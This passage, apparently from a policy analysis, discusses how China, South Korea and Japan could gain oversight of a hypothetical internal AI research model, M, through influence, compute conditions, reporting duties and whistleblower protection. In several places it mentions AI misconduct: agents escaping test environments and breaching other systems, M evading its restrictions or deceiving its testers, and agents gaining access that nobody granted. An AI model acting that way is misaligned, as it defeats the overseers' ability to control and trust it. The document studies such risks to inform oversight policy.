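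This influence extends to staff travel. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. By September, the authorities had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, even for short holidays, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. Exit rules in force since 15 September let officials stop people from leaving if they might endanger the security of the country's industry or technology. Beijing also made Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the Chinese AI company Manus, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, which cites Bloomberg.

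To run such a system, the state has to know which people and projects matter, but not whether M evades its restrictions. Officials introduced the controls to keep technology and talent in China, and the reports mention no safety questions.

A case from September 2026 comes closer to an inquiry into a company's internal conduct. InternetUA cites a report that the CAC was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' requests to Anthropic's model Claude. This suggests that the regulator can investigate how a company runs a public product when it has a reason to. But the suspicion concerned users' data, and both companies run public services through which the problem could be discovered.

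Companies also resist giving the government data. *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, an issue of the ChinAI newsletter, cites Financial Times reporting that Alibaba and Tencent refused to hand over customers' loan data for a national credit scoring scheme. Test results for an unreleased model are at least as commercially sensitive, and a developer may fear that officials would leak them to a competitor.

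*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government is also leading a project to evaluate AI models, with data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns. If M's developer ran this benchmark before release and sent in the results, the government would learn something about M, but it would learn little about automated research from tests on the topics Chen names.

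There is no public evidence that any of these channels has given the Chinese government safety information about an internal research model. Officials may still have received some through private conversations, which would leave no public record. But without public evidence, outsiders cannot rely on informal influence as a substitute for a reporting duty.

### Public money, computing power and purchasing

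Governments can attach conditions to what they pay for. South Korea has the most obvious opportunity to do so. Its AI budget rose from 3.3 trillion won in 2025 to 10.1 trillion won in 2026, according to ITIF, and it is planning a National AI Computing Center. Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, the state is to develop shared computing power and datasets. China's central government coordinates a wide range of companies and institutions more actively than the US government does, according to *China's AI Policies* (2026).

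A state that supplies computing power can learn the size of a training run without asking the developer. Suppose a public centre lends the laboratory 20,000 chips, each of which performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 8 × 10^18, so training M would take

(1.2 × 10^26) ÷ (8 × 10^18) = 1.5 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 174 days. The centre's own usage records would show that somebody had probably trained a model above South Korea's threshold. They would not show what M did afterwards, unless M's research also ran on the centre's chips and the operator kept suitable logs.

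The shortage of chips makes such conditions easier to impose. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after the World AI Conference in Shanghai, found that Chinese laboratories have adapted to the shortage but still want more high-end chips. A developer that depends on state-supplied chips would probably accept a reporting condition that it would oppose in a law. A company able to train M might have enough chips of its own to decline the offer.

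Purchasing conditions could reach M only through the firm's chatbot, since the laboratory has nothing to sell.

None of the three governments is publicly known to have obtained safety information about an internal research model through a grant, a computing contract or a purchase. Some public money is instead tied to releasing a model, such as the Chinese local subsidies for completed filings.

### Do the rules encourage companies to hold models back?

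If duties begin with a public service, a developer can avoid them for M by keeping it in the laboratory. The firm could still train a smaller model on M's output and file that model with the CAC. Regulators keep using this trigger. The CAC's December 2025 draft on AI companions also left in-house use outside its scope, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*.

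Companies have a reason to hold back strong models even without regulation. Kwon and Casper argue that companies will want to keep their most capable systems for work too valuable or too risky to expose to outsiders. A filing that takes about two months adds a little to that incentive. No Chinese developer is publicly known to have kept a model in-house to avoid filing.

Z.ai's recent behaviour, however, suggests commercial pressure to release models quickly. It released two flagship models within 53 days in mid-2026. South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI’s stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* reported that its shares had risen nearly 820% since it listed in January, and described Chinese developers as competing for users who wanted an alternative to expensive American models. The share price reflects much more than one release, but a company in this position loses money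 and attention if it waits. When Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said it was, to the best of his knowledge, the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Early release is not always safer than holding a model back. Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it cannot control how people modify GLM-5.3 once the weights are public. A rule that pushed developers to publish sooner just so regulators could see their models might do more harm than good.

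The public-service trigger probably affects when companies do safety work more than whether they release. Asia Society found that China's leading laboratories generally treat safety as a compliance task, not a research priority of their own. If so, they will do most of it shortly before a launch, when M has already spent months training its successor. Published results are consistent with this. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese companies since 2021 and found safety results for only 31. Only nine models had results available by the day of launch. These figures show how little outsiders can see, but they don't measure how much testing takes place, because the companies may have run private tests and the results they send to the CAC do not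 normally become public.

### Could the research move to another country?

FPF says companies may engage in regulatory arbitrage, moving development to countries with lighter rules, but that it is not yet clear whether they will. On paper, a South Korean firm could escape the AI Basic Act's safety duty by moving M's research to Japan. It would avoid the cost of a risk assessment and the risk of a small fine, but it would have to find a new cluster and persuade its researchers to move. FPF also lists data, computing power and talent as factors that matter, and for a model of M's size they would almost certainly matter more than regulation.

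A Chinese developer would face more obstacles. In October 2026 Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models, agents and computing clusters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that the controls would cover transferring a model or running it on servers abroad, but not giving foreign users access through an app, a website or an API. The developer could therefore run M in Shanghai and sell access to it in Singapore, but would need approval to move M to a research centre there. The travel controls might also keep M's researchers in China.

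The same proposal could discourage open release, because publishing weights also transfers the technology. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, and Concordia AI concluded that the controls would not end open-weight releases. But if registration became slow or unpredictable, it would give developers a stronger reason to keep models in-house than the Interim Measures do.

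There is no public evidence that a developer has moved AI research into or out of any of the three countries because of their AI rules.

### The case for leaving research free

Supporters of light regulation argue that their countries need to catch up. FPF cites a Stanford ranking that put Japan 12th for private AI investment. In China, two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a comprehensive AI law because it would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology, according to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

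This is a good argument against licences and long approval procedures, but a much weaker one against a duty to report serious incidents, which requires almost nothing of a careful developer until something goes wrong. A high compute threshold would also exempt companies that are far behind, since they are unlikely to train models as large as M.

Cost is a more serious problem for small laboratories. The Stimson Center's July 2026 paper on South Korea's AI Basic Act reports that 98% of 101 AI start-ups surveyed by the South Korean organisation Startup Alliance in December 2025 did not feel ready to comply with the Act. The paper adds that small companies often lack legal and compliance staff. But the survey concerned the whole Act, including its rules on labelling and high-impact AI, and hardly any start-up could afford 10^26 operations. The survey is therefore better evidence for a high threshold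 for duties on in-house research than for having no duties at all.

ITIF's proposal to test systems after deployment fits the argument that a model without users does little harm. ITIF also wants MSIT to request only the information strictly necessary to check compliance. Officials would then spend their time on systems that affect the public, and companies' trade secrets would be less likely to leak.

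The best reply is that a model can harm people outside the company before it has any customers. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, discusses recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments and breached other systems. Kwon and Casper add that decisions about internal models shape the models later released to the public. They compare AI with nuclear power, where American regulators have inspectors on site, and with medicines, where regulators see trial plans before a product reaches the market. The comparison shows that oversight before release is possible, but not that AI research is dangerous enough to need as much of it.

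Liability is a possible compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, a draft law by Zhang, Yang and other Chinese scholars, sets out situations in which developers, providers or users are liable for the misuse of AI. A developer could do its research freely but might have to pay for the consequences. As with negligence claims in Japan, liability works poorly when M passes a fault to its successor.

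### The case for limited duties

Incident reporting has the widest support of the proposed duties. Thorbecke calls for direct channels for American and Chinese companies and researchers to share safety information. Anthropic's Japanese branch also supports incident reports. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that binding Chinese rules at least as strong as SB 53 might help bring the United States back to negotiations.

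A reporting duty can work even if the regulator doesn't know beforehand which models exist. Its main weakness is that the developer decides whether an event is serious, and a company that monitors M badly will have less to report than one that monitors it well. A rule could reduce this problem by listing specific events, such as an agent obtaining access that nobody gave it. It would also have to protect confidential details, or companies would say as little as possible in their reports.

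If developers had to report large training runs, the government would know which developers to examine. Chinese scholars have proposed stronger measures. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' model law, in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), would require permits for certain development activities. A shorter draft that Chen Kun and colleagues at Nanjing University published in April 2026 has separate obligations for developers, providers, deployers and users. According to Concordia AI, the draft's high-risk activities include those with automated decision-making capabilities that may trigger systemic risk. M makes decisions about experiments by itself, so the dispute would be over whether a fault in its successor counts as a systemic risk.

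ITIF's objection that compute does not reliably predict risk applies here too, but it is weaker against a notice than against a full safety duty. A developer would spend about an hour on an unnecessary notice, compared with several months on an unnecessary safety duty. A better objection is that the notice describes M at only one point in time. Officials would learn that a large model existed, but not that its researchers had since let it launch training runs without approval. A short update whenever M received important new permissions would help, although developers and officials would argue about which permissions were important.

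If the law protected employees who report problems, they could reveal what their company leaves out of its own reports. M's researchers, for example, would be the first to know if it had deceived its testers, and very few other people would find out. An updated expert draft of a Chinese AI law added protection for such employees in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of large developers, but Kwon and Casper found no such protection in New York's RAISE Act.

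Whistleblower protection has to cover reports of dangerous conduct as well as illegal conduct. If no law requires the laboratory to assess M, a statute that covers only reports of violations would not protect a researcher who reports that the laboratory never did. Employees must also trust whoever receives the report. A Chinese researcher who needs official permission to travel abroad may hesitate to tell the same state that a strategically important project has gone wrong, even if a statute promises protection. In South Korea and Japan, the greater obstacle may be that so few people work on the largest models that an employer could easily guess who made a report.
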